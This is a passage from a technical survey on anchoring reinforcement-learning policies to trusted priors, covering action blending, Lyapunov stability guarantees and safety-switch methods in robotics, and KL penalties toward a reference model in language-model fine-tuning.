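The second counterexample requires the policy to learn to overshoot, and whether it does depends on a detail of the training code. The prior's action is again 0, the best action is 1 and λ = 4.

If training records the executed action as the policy's choice, the learner settles on 1, the action that earns the most reward, but the robot executes 0.2 after blending. If training instead records the learner's own output, together with whatever happened after blending, the learner settles on 5 and the robot executes 1. In general, this learner needs an output of prior + (1 + λ) × (best − prior), which cancels the anchor, just as an uncapped residual can. The mixing weight still affects where training starts and how quickly it moves, but not where it ends, unless the learner's output has limits. With outputs between −1 and 1, the robot can't get past 0.2.

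*Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (Cramer, Sabirov et al., 2024) compares a learner trained on executed actions with one trained on its own outputs. Each must keep a pole upright on a cart while a prior with equal weight constantly pushes left. The learner trained on executed actions correctly learned that an upright pole needs no force, so it output none. The cart then executed half the prior's push, and the pole fell. The learner trained on its own outputs learned to push right.

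A changing weight causes problems for that second learner too, because the effect of the same output changes with the weight. Cramer and colleagues fix this by giving the policy and the critic the current weight as an extra input. When they raised the learner's share steadily from 0 to 1 during training, only the version with this input succeeded.

Crediting the learner's own output lets the learner undo the prior's mistakes, but also its precautions. If the executed action is credited instead, the prior keeps its influence, but the learner can't compensate for a harmful prior. To interpret a report that a robot "runs with λ = 4", readers therefore need to know which action was credited and what limits the learner's output had.

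### What happened in the experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested CORE-RL on three tasks:

| Task | Trusted prior | Runs per λ | Best fixed λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a simulated cart | Controller based on a model with about 60% error in mass and length | 6 | about 4 |
| Drive the fourth car in a line of five | Crude rule that brakes or accelerates at fixed rates to keep its distance | 6 | about 5 |
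| Race a simulated car (the TORCS simulator) | Simple feedback controllers for steering, throttle and brakes | 5 | intermediate values |

The second task used ten-second episodes cut from recordings of real cars on an eight-mile stretch of single-lane road. Its reward penalized fuel use and near-collisions. The racing task was scored by lap time.

Across the tasks, results with a small λ generally varied widely between runs and were poor on average, while results with a large λ were consistent but improved little on the prior. The best fixed weights in the first two tasks gave the prior 80% to 83% of the action, a surprisingly large share for a method meant to improve on it. Cheng and colleagues attribute the failures at small λ in the car-following task to too little data for so wide a search, and the formula σ²/Δ² is consistent with this explanation.

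A λ that adapts during training did well on the first two tasks and best of all on the racing task, where it clearly beat both the prior and learning alone. Pretraining on the prior's actions did worse than blending.

These experiments support the direction of the effect in Theorem 1, but they can't confirm the factor 1/(1 + λ)² because they measure variance in reward, not in actions. The samples are also small. If results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from six runs spans about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. Two other learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, gave similar patterns on the first two tasks. On the racing task, neither could finish a lap without the prior, and Cheng and colleagues show no racing results for them, so the racing result comes from one algorithm with five runs per setting.

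### Letting the weight follow the learner's uncertainty

The simplest way to loosen an anchor over time is to follow a fixed schedule. *UniBYD* (2025), a method for teaching robot hands from human demonstrations, starts by executing the demonstrated action and reduces its share linearly to zero. This protects a weak policy early in training, but the schedule gives the demonstrated action the same weight in every situation, and no anchor remains at the end.

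The adaptive version of CORE-RL uses the critic's surprise instead. At each step the critic has predicted the total future reward, and one step later it can compare that prediction with the reward that arrived plus its new prediction. The gap is the temporal-difference error, δ. Cheng and colleagues set

λ = λmax × (1 − e^(−C|δ|))

where the designer chooses λmax and C. A large surprise brings the prior in, and accurate predictions hand control to the learner. Since δ for the current step isn't available until the next one, the robot uses the previous step's value. The signal has weaknesses. Rana and colleagues find it noisy in practice, and it says nothing about how good the prior is. In terms of the formula, it tracks something like σ and ignores Δ.

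Bayesian Controller Fusion, the method of Rana and colleagues, comes closer to the full formula. Both the prior and the learned policy produce a Gaussian distribution over actions, and the method multiplies the two. The resulting average action weights each side by the other's variance, so that

λ = learned policy's variance / prior's variance

This is σ²/Δ² with the prior's variance in place of its squared error. To estimate the learned policy's variance, the method trains ten policies and measures the spread of their combined predictions, which is wider in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. To estimate the prior's variance, it simulates sensor noise and measures how much the controller's action changes. The designer sets a minimum for the prior's variance.

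In practice that minimum almost always applied, so the designer in effect chose Δ by hand. On a navigation task with commands between −1 and 1, a minimum standard deviation between 0.5 and 1 worked best. The policy failed to learn with much smaller values, because the prior dominated, and with values above 1, because the prior had too little influence.

With suitable settings the method did well. Rana and colleagues compared the largest improvement over the prior on two simulated tasks, navigating past obstacles and reaching with an arm while keeping it in an easily movable posture. Each method had ten runs:

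| Method | Navigation | Reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Controller Fusion | 116% | 282% |
| Preset switch from prior to learned policy | 109% | 229% |
| Residual | 95% | 110% |
| CORE-RL with adaptive λ | 42% | failed to learn |
| KL penalty | 21% | failed to learn |

Even a crude prior, a controller that drove straight at the goal and ignored obstacles, helped the policy learn, though a random one didn't. Safe exploration required a more careful prior, since the straight-line controller crashed into things. With the careful controller, on one fixed route, the method trained without any collisions, while every other method that used the prior had several.

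The results on real robots are a good argument for keeping the prior after training. The team moved its simulation-trained policies directly to hardware:

| | Office route 1 | Office route 2 | Arm: successful reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 274 seconds | 277 seconds | 98.2% |
| Learned policy alone | collided | collided | 78.6% |
| Blend | 135 seconds | 117 seconds | 98.2% |

On the first route, the learned policy failed in a region where its ten networks disagreed, and the blend got through by relying more on the prior. This works only if the networks disagree where they haven't learned what to do. Early in training, all ten tend to output values near zero, so they agree before they have learned anything. Rana and colleagues observed that the spread was too small at that stage, though it grew after a few updates.

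Cramer and colleagues measure disagreement among five critics instead of ten policies. Their algorithm, CHEQ, gives the learner full control when the critics' predictions differ little and reduces its share linearly to 20% as they differ more. This corresponds to a mixing weight λ between 0 and 4. They tested CHEQ on a simulated racing car with a cautious controller that follows the centre line, using ten runs per method. CHEQ was about as fast as unanchored learning by the end and left the track less often during training. A version that updated its networks 20 times per step left the track fewer than 20 times on average over the whole training run. A fixed equal blend had fewer failures than the basic version of CHEQ but was much slower around the track.

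Adding the weight as an input to CORE-RL also improved its reward and reduced its failures, which supports the point about credit. CORE-RL's results in these comparisons depend heavily on tuning, though. Rana and colleagues found that it held the policy too close to the prior. In Cramer and colleagues' tests, it learned most steadily with λmax = 7 and C = 0.02. At those settings, a temporal-difference error of 1 gives the prior only 12% of the action, and the car crashed often.

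After training, the policies were tested on ten tracks they had never seen. The controller alone finished all of them. The two versions of CHEQ were faster but failed in 3 and 5 of 100 attempts. In those cases the critics detected the unfamiliar situation and handed over to the controller, as intended, but the controller couldn't save the car. A controller's safety record covers only the situations its own driving leads to, and a faster policy can hand over in a situation the controller would never have entered.

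### Letting the weight follow the reward, or the danger

None of these methods measures how wrong the prior is. One way to find out is to let training choose the weight that earns the most reward. Cao and colleagues included a blend of this kind in a comparison on four simulated tasks. The figures are average numbers of safety violations over five runs:

| Method | Cart-pole | Insulin dosing | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
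|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without a prior | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Residual on a safe controller | 16 | 48 | 1,259 | 523 |
| Blend, weight chosen for reward | 40 | 0 | 47,150 | 961 |
| Blend, weight tied to danger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the quadrotor, the reward-driven blend had about 19 times as many violations as learning with no prior. The exact ratio means little because the runs differed enormously, but the blend clearly didn't reduce violations there. As training lowered the prior's weight, violations rose sharply and learning stalled.

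The last row is the method that Cao and colleagues propose, AutoSafe. A monitor rates the current situation with a margin m, from 1 (well inside the safe region) to 0 (at its edge), and

prior's share = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

The prior's share is always 0 when m = 1 and 1 when m = 0, and the number p determines the share in between. Halfway to the edge, the prior's share is 38% when p = 1 and 8% when p = 5. Training adjusts p along with the rest of the policy, so reward influences the weight. When the researchers gave the cart a target further from the position that the safe controller steers toward, training raised p and the prior's share fell. This is the predicted response to a worse prior, but it could equally weaken a precaution. Training can't change the endpoints, however, so the safe controller always has full control at the edge.

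That last rule probably explains most of the safety. A hard switch to the same kind of controller, with no blending, also had no violations on the first two tasks and very few on the four-legged robot, although it averaged 50 violations on the quadrotor. Blending mainly improved learning. On the quadrotor, it earned a return of 741, against 18 for the hard switch. The zero violation counts also depend on the safe controller and danger monitor both being correct, which requires a model of the system.

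### What theory adds

Two theoretical papers from 2026 study how much a reference policy speeds up learning. Both penalize divergence from the reference instead of averaging actions, but the trade-off is similar. The penalty coefficient β sets the strength of the anchor. When the divergence is KL, β is the reward subtracted per nat.

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, works out how much data a learner needs to get within ε of the best achievable score, penalty included. For a problem with K combinations of situation and action and a planning horizon of H steps, the number of samples is roughly

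K × H³ / (ε × max(ε, β))

leaving out logarithmic factors and a smaller term. Without a penalty, it is K × H³/ε². So when β is larger than ε, the anchor cuts the data requirement by a factor of β/ε, which is tenfold for β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. Liu also proves that, for small enough ε, no algorithm can do substantially better.

The saving applies only to finding the best anchored policy. With a reference that chooses at random among A actions at each of H steps, the penalty can lower the best score by as much as β × H × ln(A). To get within ε of the best unanchored policy, a designer must therefore make β smaller than ε by a factor of about H × ln(A), and the saving disappears at that setting. The factor is 230 for 100 steps and ten actions. If β is large enough, the reference itself is good enough by the penalized measure, and no data is needed. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*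 (2026) likewise cautions that, in learning from a fixed dataset, a fast learning rate under a strong penalty may only mean that there was little to learn.

Liu's result assumes a finite problem in which the learner can sample any action in any situation on request. A physical robot has to reach a situation before it can try anything there, and a reference policy can also help it get there. Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, study references that move through all the situations quickly. They show that the benefit depends on the fraction of the reference's probability for each action that the learned policy is guaranteed to keep. For a penalty on KL(learned to prior), this fraction is at least e^(−R/β), where R is the largest gap in estimated value between two actions in the same situation. With R = 1, that is 37% at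 β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 0.2. A larger β keeps more of the reference, which strengthens the guarantees on learning speed and exploration but also raises the bound on bias.

Experiments by Roger and colleagues show that the choice of reference matters as well as the strength of the anchor. An agent had to move between two rooms joined by a narrow corridor, using either a reference that favoured the doorway or one that moved at random. When attempts to enter the corridor succeeded only 5% of the time, the doorway reference cut planning iterations by a factor of 2.4 and data-gathering time by a factor of up to 5. When every attempt succeeded, it barely affected planning and tripled data-gathering time, because the agent kept heading for a doorway it could have found anyway. They leave open how quickly the anchor strength β should fall during training, so a designer who wants to reduce it over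 time has to find a schedule by trial and error.

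## How to tell whether a physical system will stay in its safe region

Proving that a robot will stay upright requires a model of how it moves and a controller that can tolerate some interference. A mixing weight that earns good reward isn't proof, and neither is a tight cap on corrections, because the same small change in action can be harmless in one state and cause a crash in another. Cheng and colleagues offer a proof for their blend of learned and prior actions, but it holds only under conditions that a designer has to check.

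### Lyapunov functions and robust controllers

A weight bouncing on a spring eventually comes to rest because friction drains its energy, and we can know this without tracing every possible bounce. A Lyapunov function, V, lets us apply the same reasoning to other systems. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If a controller makes that number fall whenever the system is away from the target, the system settles there.

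Lyapunov functions also help find forward invariant sets, which a system never leaves once it is inside. For example, the states where V is at most 10 form a sublevel set of V. If V is falling at the edge of this set, the system can't leave, because leaving would require V to rise above 10. V can still rise and fall inside the set, so the argument also covers a robot that keeps getting jostled and never quite comes to rest.

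Robust controllers tolerate disturbances and errors in the model. Cheng and colleagues use an H-infinity controller, which minimizes the worst-case ratio of the resulting control error to the disturbance. The design procedure starts from a linear model of the system near its target and produces a feedback rule and a matrix P. The Lyapunov function is V = sᵀPs, where s is the vector of the system's deviations from the target.

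### Treating the learned policy as a disturbance

The blended action equals the prior's action plus 1/(1 + λ) times the gap between the learned action and the prior's. In their Theorem 2, Cheng and colleagues let the robust controller do its usual job and treat the rest as one more disturbance of limited size. Three effects then change V:

- The controller pulls V down at a rate of at least σ_m‖s‖². Here ‖s‖ is the distance from the target, and σ_m is a number from the design procedure that measures robustness.
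- Errors in the model push V up at a rate of at most 2‖P‖C_D‖s‖, where C_D is the largest model error and ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch a vector.
- The learned policy pushes V up at a rate of at most 2‖PB₂‖C_π‖s‖/(1 + λ), where C_π is the largest gap between the learned and prior actions, and the matrix B₂ describes how actions move the system.

The pull grows with the square of the distance and the pushes grow only in proportion to it. Far enough from the target, the pull must win. That happens beyond

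radius = [2‖P‖C_D + 2‖PB₂‖C_π/(1 + λ)] / σ_m

With ‖P‖ = ‖PB₂‖ = σ_m = 1, C_D = 0.1 and C_π = 2, the radius is:

| λ | Prior's share of the action | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.6 |
| 19 | 95% | 0.4 |
| No learned action | 100% | 0.2 |

The last 0.2 of the radius comes entirely from model error, so no mixing weight λ can remove it. Each further reduction also requires a larger increase in λ than the one before. Reducing the radius from 1.0 to 0.5 means raising λ from 4 to about 12.

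This gives a designer a second way to choose λ, besides picking the value that earns the most reward, and the two methods can give different values. The conflict is greatest for the adaptive version of CORE-RL, which lets λ fall towards zero when the critic predicts well. The only radius that holds throughout is then the one for λ = 0, which is 4.2 in this example. Setting a minimum λ would restore a tighter guarantee.

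### What the guarantee assumes

Each constant in the formula stands for something that has to be true of the real system:

- The linear model must be good enough for the controller to stabilize the system throughout some region around the target. Motor limits restrict this region, because far from the target the controller may call for more force than the motors can deliver.
- The model error must stay below C_D everywhere in that region, for every action the blend might take. Test data reveal only the largest error seen so far, which may be smaller than the true maximum.
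- The learned action must stay within C_π of the prior's. Gaussian exploration noise has no upper limit, so a program has to clip the learned action before blending. If both actions range from −10 to 10, C_π could be as large as 20.
- The system must start inside the region where the controller works.

The proof also treats time as continuous, while a digital controller holds each action until its next update. Cheng and colleagues say a similar analysis is possible for discrete time steps.

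### The stated ball may be too small

According to Theorem 2, the ball with this radius is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it stays inside. The proof in the paper's Appendix D shows only that V falls everywhere outside the ball. This doesn't establish the theorem's claim, because V can fall while the system moves further from the target.

Suppose someone pulls the weight on a spring 1 unit from its resting point and lets go. Its energy never rises, but if the spring is stiff, the weight may pass back through the resting point at a speed of nearly 5 units. The distance in Theorem 2 combines all the deviations, including speeds, so this distance grows from 1 to nearly 5.

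The argument shows that the system can't leave the smallest level set of V that contains the whole ball. This set is an ellipsoid that can reach up to √κ times as far as the ball, where κ is the ratio of P's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. With κ = 25, the guaranteed distance at λ = 4 is 5.0 instead of 1.0. The ellipsoid also has to fit inside the region where the assumptions hold, because otherwise V might stop falling partway. For the same reason, the system has to start in a level set that lies wholly inside that region, not just anywhere in it.

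The ellipsoid V ≤ c is more useful than the ball in one respect, because a designer can work out a separate limit for each quantity in the state. On a cart-pole, the distance ‖s‖ mixes metres, radians and speeds, and a ball of radius 1.0 would allow the pole to lean by one radian, or 57 degrees. In the ellipsoid, the largest possible lean is √(c·(P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ), where i is the position of the lean angle in s. If that is below the angle at which the pole falls, the large overall distance may not matter.

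### What happened on the cart-pole

Cheng and colleagues tested CORE-RL on three tasks. Only the cart-pole task used an H-infinity controller as its prior, so Theorem 2 applies only to that task. They plotted the largest deviation of the cart's position and the pole's angle over all training episodes for several values of λ. The system moved into a region around the upright position and stayed there throughout training, and the region shrank as λ increased.

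This agrees with the trend in the formula. But the plot shows regions that were measured rather than calculated from the constants, so it doesn't test whether the formula gives the right size. The reward also penalized the pole's angle and the cart's distance from the centre, so it trained the policy to stay near the target. The theorem is supposed to cover policies that push away from the target too, and testing that requires a policy designed to do so.

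### A budget that depends on the current error

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, ran such a test on a six-joint robot arm. Their trusted prior combines a conventional controller that plans a few steps ahead with an observer that estimates and cancels outside disturbances. The learned policy adds torque to cancel whatever the observer misses.

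Their guarantee rests on input-to-state stability. A system has this property if limited disturbances cause only limited errors, and the errors die away once the disturbances stop. Here it takes the form

V(next step) − V(now) ≤ −c‖x‖² + g × (size of the uncancelled disturbance)

where x is the tracking error in joint positions and speeds, and V is the cost the controller expects over its planning period. The constant c measures how strongly the controller reduces errors, and g measures how strongly disturbances increase them.

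Suppose the designer wants errors to settle within a radius r. At that radius, the controller can absorb a disturbance of up to cr²/g, which Kim and colleagues reserve for the outside world. The policy gets the controller's remaining strength:

budget = (c/g) × (‖x‖² − r²), or zero when ‖x‖ is below r

If the policy's torque exceeds this limit, the program scales it down to the limit without changing its direction. V can then never increase outside the radius, even if the policy applies torque in the worst possible direction. The limit grows with the error because the controller applies more corrective torque when the arm is further off course.

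The exact budget is too small to be of much use. With c = 9.65, g = 2.02 and r = 0.05, it allows about 0.04 newton-metres at a typical error of 0.1, but the policy needs to cancel disturbances on the order of newton-metres. Kim and colleagues therefore multiply the budget by 3.5 and cap it at 3 newton-metres. Their formula then gives a guaranteed radius of √(r² + 3g/c), or about 0.79, which is 16 times the original.

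The factor of 3.5 doesn't appear in that formula. A constant cap of 3 newton-metres would guarantee the same radius, so once the designers relax the budget, making it depend on the error no longer contributes to the proof, though it may still help in practice.

The guarantee also reserves only 0.012 newton-metres for outside disturbances, far less than the arm meets. If 1 newton-metre of disturbance goes uncancelled, the same inequality gives a radius of 0.46 with no learned policy, and about 0.9 if the policy adds its full 3 newton-metres in the wrong direction. The inequality can also fail in some states because Kim and colleagues took the 10th percentile of c and the 90th percentile of g from simulated runs, rather than the true worst cases. They assume that a region where it holds exists, but don't compute one.

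The practical results are better than the guarantee. The researchers replaced the learned policy with one that pushed as hard as it could in the direction of the disturbance. Without the budget, the arm's error grew far beyond that of the controller alone, but with the budget it stayed within the theoretical bound.

Clipping to the relaxed budget didn't visibly reduce performance. It raised the final reward and prevented a collapse in reward that otherwise happened partway through training and took tens of iterations to recover from. On the real arm, the complete system cut average tracking error from 25.7 to 18.5 mm on a circular path and from 27.8 to 23.1 mm on a figure-eight.

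Clipping can interfere more in other systems. In *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) describe one of their earlier methods, which adjusts a learned torque whenever it would stop a Lyapunov function from falling. On arms with many joints, the adjustment was active about 70% of the time. A filter that intervenes this often largely determines how the robot behaves, and the learner usually gets no feedback on the action it chose.

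Some methods bound the correction without proving stability. In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) cap the corrections to a frozen policy and shrink any component that opposes the policy's own action, so that the corrections are less able to cancel it. In simulation, this cut a four-legged robot's recovery time after a sudden change, such as extra weight, by up to 87%. But Jayasinghe and colleagues only assume, as plausible, that the frozen policy is input-to-state stable, and they state that their result about the corrections is not a stability theorem. If the change is large enough to make the original action harmful, their rule shrinks the corrections that the robot needs.

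### Handing control back to the prior

A designer can let the learned policy act freely and hand control to the trusted controller only when the system nears danger. In the earlier example, the car has 51 metres of road ahead and the controller needs 50 to stop. A monitor can prevent a crash by handing over when the remaining road equals the controller's stopping distance. Until then, the learned policy can use up the spare metre in any way.

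A handover to the prior can come too late to rescue the system, as it sometimes did for Cramer and colleagues' racing car. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that predicts before each action whether the prior could still rescue the system afterwards. The designer assigns a cost to unsafe events and sets a limit on the total. At every step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior. If the sum would reach the limit, the prior takes over.

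SOOPER makes the prediction cautious by learning several models of how the system moves and adding a penalty wherever they disagree. It also trains the policy inside these models, ending an attempt as soon as the prior would take over. The policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there, so it learns to avoid handovers when it can earn more without them.

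Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every training episode. This is weaker than forward invariance. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05, the guarantee allows a crash at the start of one episode in 20. Discounting also makes later crashes count for less. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a crash at step 300 adds only 0.049 to the discounted cost, so the limit would allow a crash at that step in every episode. Wendl and colleagues name constraints on particular states as future work.

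The proof assumes that the prior meets the limit under every model considered plausible at the start, and that the true dynamics are among those models. It also assumes Gaussian noise and dynamics that are smooth to a known degree. In practice, the algorithm uses a set of neural networks, whose disagreement is only an estimate of the true uncertainty. The proof also requires the prior to stay in control for the rest of the episode once it takes over, which someone writing the code could miss because the rule printed in the theorem could be read as a fresh test at every step.

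SOOPER kept its measured costs within the limits throughout training on five simulated tasks where the prior policy had been trained under different dynamics. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs on the car, SOOPER earned roughly twice the prior policy's reward and kept the average cost within the limit.

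This kind of switch protects only what the cost function covers, because nothing keeps the learned policy close to the prior while it is in control. If the designers left a precaution out of the cost function, the policy can drop it without triggering a handover.

### When the rescue sometimes fails

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler trigger. The designer defines a safe region by a walking robot's height and tilt. When the robot leaves the region, a separate recovery controller takes over and tries to bring it back to standing, then the learned policy resumes. The region starts small and grows during training.

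SafeExplorer's main theorem concerns learning and doesn't guarantee safety. The recovery controller chooses some of the actions, and a standard algorithm such as PPO would wrongly treat them as the learned policy's own. SafeExplorer leaves those steps out of the policy's update but still counts their effect on reward. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve the combined system. The full algorithm also trains the policy to imitate successful recoveries, which the theorem doesn't cover.

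They compared total falls during training with those of ordinary PPO, using ten runs per robot in simulation:

| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction after counting falls while training the recovery controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (a runner confined to a plane) | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant (four legs) | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
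| Go1 (model of a commercial four-legged robot) | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column is the fairer comparison for anyone who doesn't yet have a recovery controller. Someone who already has one, or can reuse it for many tasks, gets closer to the larger figures.

Safety depends heavily on the quality of the recovery controller. On the Ant, 8.7% of the controller's interventions ended in a fall. In tests with a different walking robot, poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone, and the robot failed to learn its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery controller succeeds before relying on it.

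The same experiments included an algorithm called CPO (constrained policy optimization), which has no recovery controller and is designed to keep the average number of falls below a set limit. On the Ant, it fell about as often as SafeExplorer but earned less than half the reward. On the Go1, it settled at 0.96 falls per episode, against a limit of 0.05. Over all of training it fell 37,364 times, more than twice as often as PPO. So knowing an algorithm's stated limit on violations doesn't replace counting them.

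### Checking each update before accepting it

A third approach acts on the policy's parameters. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, propose a method called SCPO, which starts with a safe controller plus a learned correction of zero. Each training update then goes through these steps:

1. Ordinary training proposes a change to the parameters.
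2. The program runs the changed policy on a set of test scenarios and measures how close it comes to breaking each safety constraint.
3. Using this result and those of recent updates, it finds the change closest to the proposed one that it expects to satisfy every constraint. This step is called projection.
4. It tests the new candidate too. If the candidate fails, the program makes its estimates more cautious and tries again.

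If the projection succeeds, updating a safe policy produces another safe policy. One constraint requires a Lyapunov function to decrease at no less than a chosen fraction of the rate the safe controller guarantees. The learned policy can therefore use part of the controller's safety margin, and its actions can differ from the controller's by any amount the constraints allow. If the constraints hold at every state in the safe region, the region remains forward invariant after every update.

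In practice, the program can check only a finite number of scenarios. Testing each candidate ensures that the policy satisfies the constraints in those scenarios, but it could miss a dangerous state between them. The second step also runs the unprojected policy, which may be unsafe, so a designer would want to run it in a simulator. The result then depends on how accurately the simulator models the real system.

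Cao, Borrelli and Joa tested the method on two small problems. In the first, a network had to fit a curve while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4, although parts of the curve lay outside those limits. With projection, the output followed the curve up to the limit and stopped there. A version that only penalized violations went outside the limits.

The second problem was to bring a moving point to rest at a target while imitating a deliberately harmful expert. From many starting states, the expert failed to reach the target without breaking a constraint. The learned policy became more like the expert but could still reach the target from the states where the safe controller could. Both problems are far simpler than controlling a walking robot. The method is also conservative because it builds each change out of recent ones. If all of those lead towards danger, it cannot search for a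 safe direction that training hasn't already tried.

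## How to penalize divergence from a reference language model

Designers usually anchor a language model through its reward. For each prompt, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(learned to reference)

where the divergence covers the whole response. The penalty coefficient β is the price of one nat in units of reward. The finished model runs without its reference, unlike a blended controller, so the anchor protects only as far as the penalty shaped the model during training.

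### The best policy under the penalty

Write ref(y) for the reference model's probability of a response y, and r(y) for its reward. Now define a target policy

target(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[target(y)/ref(y)] + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the objective, ref(y) cancels and leaves

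objective = β ln Z − β × KL(learned to target)

The first term doesn't depend on the learned policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when the learned policy equals the target, so the target is the optimal policy. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the training as moving the model towards a fixed target.

Two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. If one earns 1 unit more, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of e^(1/β). A very large β therefore reproduces the reference. As β shrinks to zero, the policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses. Korbak and Perez (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as evidence.

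### From melodies to chatbots

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to networks that generate melodies and molecules. For melodies, they trained a network on existing ones, froze a copy as the reference, and rewarded the learned policy for following rules of music theory. They also tried a simpler reward, which added the log-probability of each note under the frozen copy but didn't subtract its log-probability under the learned policy. The best policy under that reward is deterministic. A bonus for text that is likely under the reference is therefore not a KL penalty and does nothing to preserve variety.

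*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the penalty to language models trained on human judgements. People picked the best of four texts, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained GPT-2 to score well on the reward model. The penalty kept the text in the range where the reward model was reliable. In the style tasks, people rated only the style, so the task also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent.

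*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, used a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model as the reference. Because reinforcement learning had worsened results on public benchmarks, the final recipe also trained the model to keep predicting its original pretraining text. Raising the probability of sampled text amounts to reducing forward KL from the source of that text, so InstructGPT was in effect anchored to the SFT model by reverse KL and to the pretraining data by forward KL.

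The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio for the response is a sum over tokens. That makes the penalty easy to compute:

1. The learned policy writes a response.
2. Both models compute the probability of each token in it, given the text before it.
3. The program charges β × ln(learned probability / reference probability) for each token.
4. The reward for the whole response arrives at the last token.
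5. A standard algorithm such as PPO updates the learned policy.

If the policy gives a token a probability of 40% and the reference gives it 20%, the penalty is β ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69β. A token that the policy makes less likely than the reference does has a negative penalty, but the expected penalty over responses sampled from the policy is never negative. At an average divergence of 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token response has a total divergence of 10 nats.

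### How the penalty relates to blending

Robot policies often output an average action plus Gaussian noise. Take two such policies with the same noise variance σ², the learned one centred on a and the prior on b. For any action u, the log ratio of their probabilities is [(u − b)² − (u − a)²]/(2σ²). Averaging this over the learned policy's actions gives

KL = (a − b)²/(2σ²)

which is the same in both directions. The KL penalty is therefore a penalty on squared distance between actions, the same quantity that appears in the lemma behind control blending.

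If the reward falls by (k/2)(a − best)² as the action moves away from the best one, the penalized optimum is (best + λ × b)/(1 + λ), where b is the prior's action and λ = β/(kσ²). This is the same as the blend formula. With k = 1, σ = 0.1 and β = 0.04, the mixing weight λ is 4, and the robot goes a fifth of the way from the prior's action to the best one. A hand-written controller has no noise, so the designer has to choose σ, and halving it makes the anchor four times as strong. Although the two methods share an optimum, Cheng and colleagues and Rana and colleagues both got worse results from training with penalties than with blends.

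### How rare a rare behaviour stays

Suppose the reference model does something once in a million responses, and this behaviour earns 1 unit more reward than anything else. The optimum multiplies its odds by e^(1/β):

| β | Probability at the optimum | Divergence used (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 0.000001 |
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.072 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

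The change is abrupt. At β = 0.1 the behaviour appears in about one response in 46, and at half that β it appears in nearly all of them. A designer who knows the extra reward can work backwards:

smallest safe β = extra reward / ln(highest acceptable odds / reference odds)

Keeping this behaviour below one in a thousand takes a β of about 0.145, and keeping it below one in 100,000 takes about 0.43.

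The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to a variance of 1 on the reference model's own text. They used β = 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. At 0.03, scoring one standard deviation higher multiplies a response's odds by about 3 × 10¹⁴, so the penalty could not keep a one-in-a-million behaviour rare if it scored even half a standard deviation above the rest. The frequency of common behaviours can also change greatly. The reference model began 10% of its news summaries with the first three words of the article, and the trained model began 78% of them that way.

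Training may stop before the policy reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found a sizeable gap between the two after 2 million samples, although longer training mostly closed it. A behaviour that the reference model produces once in a million samples would appear only about twice in 2 million, so a short run might barely reinforce it, but it would be unwise to credit the anchor with that protection.

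A hard KL budget instead caps the divergence, however much reward is at stake. With a budget of 1 nat, the probability of the one-in-a-million behaviour can rise to about 9.5%, and with 10 nats to about 76%. A reward-maximizing policy will use the whole budget on an exploit even if it scores only a hundredth of a unit above everything else. The budget is also often an average over prompts, which lets the policy diverge far more on some prompts than on others. An average of 1 nat is enough to make the behaviour certain on 7% of prompts and leave the others unchanged.

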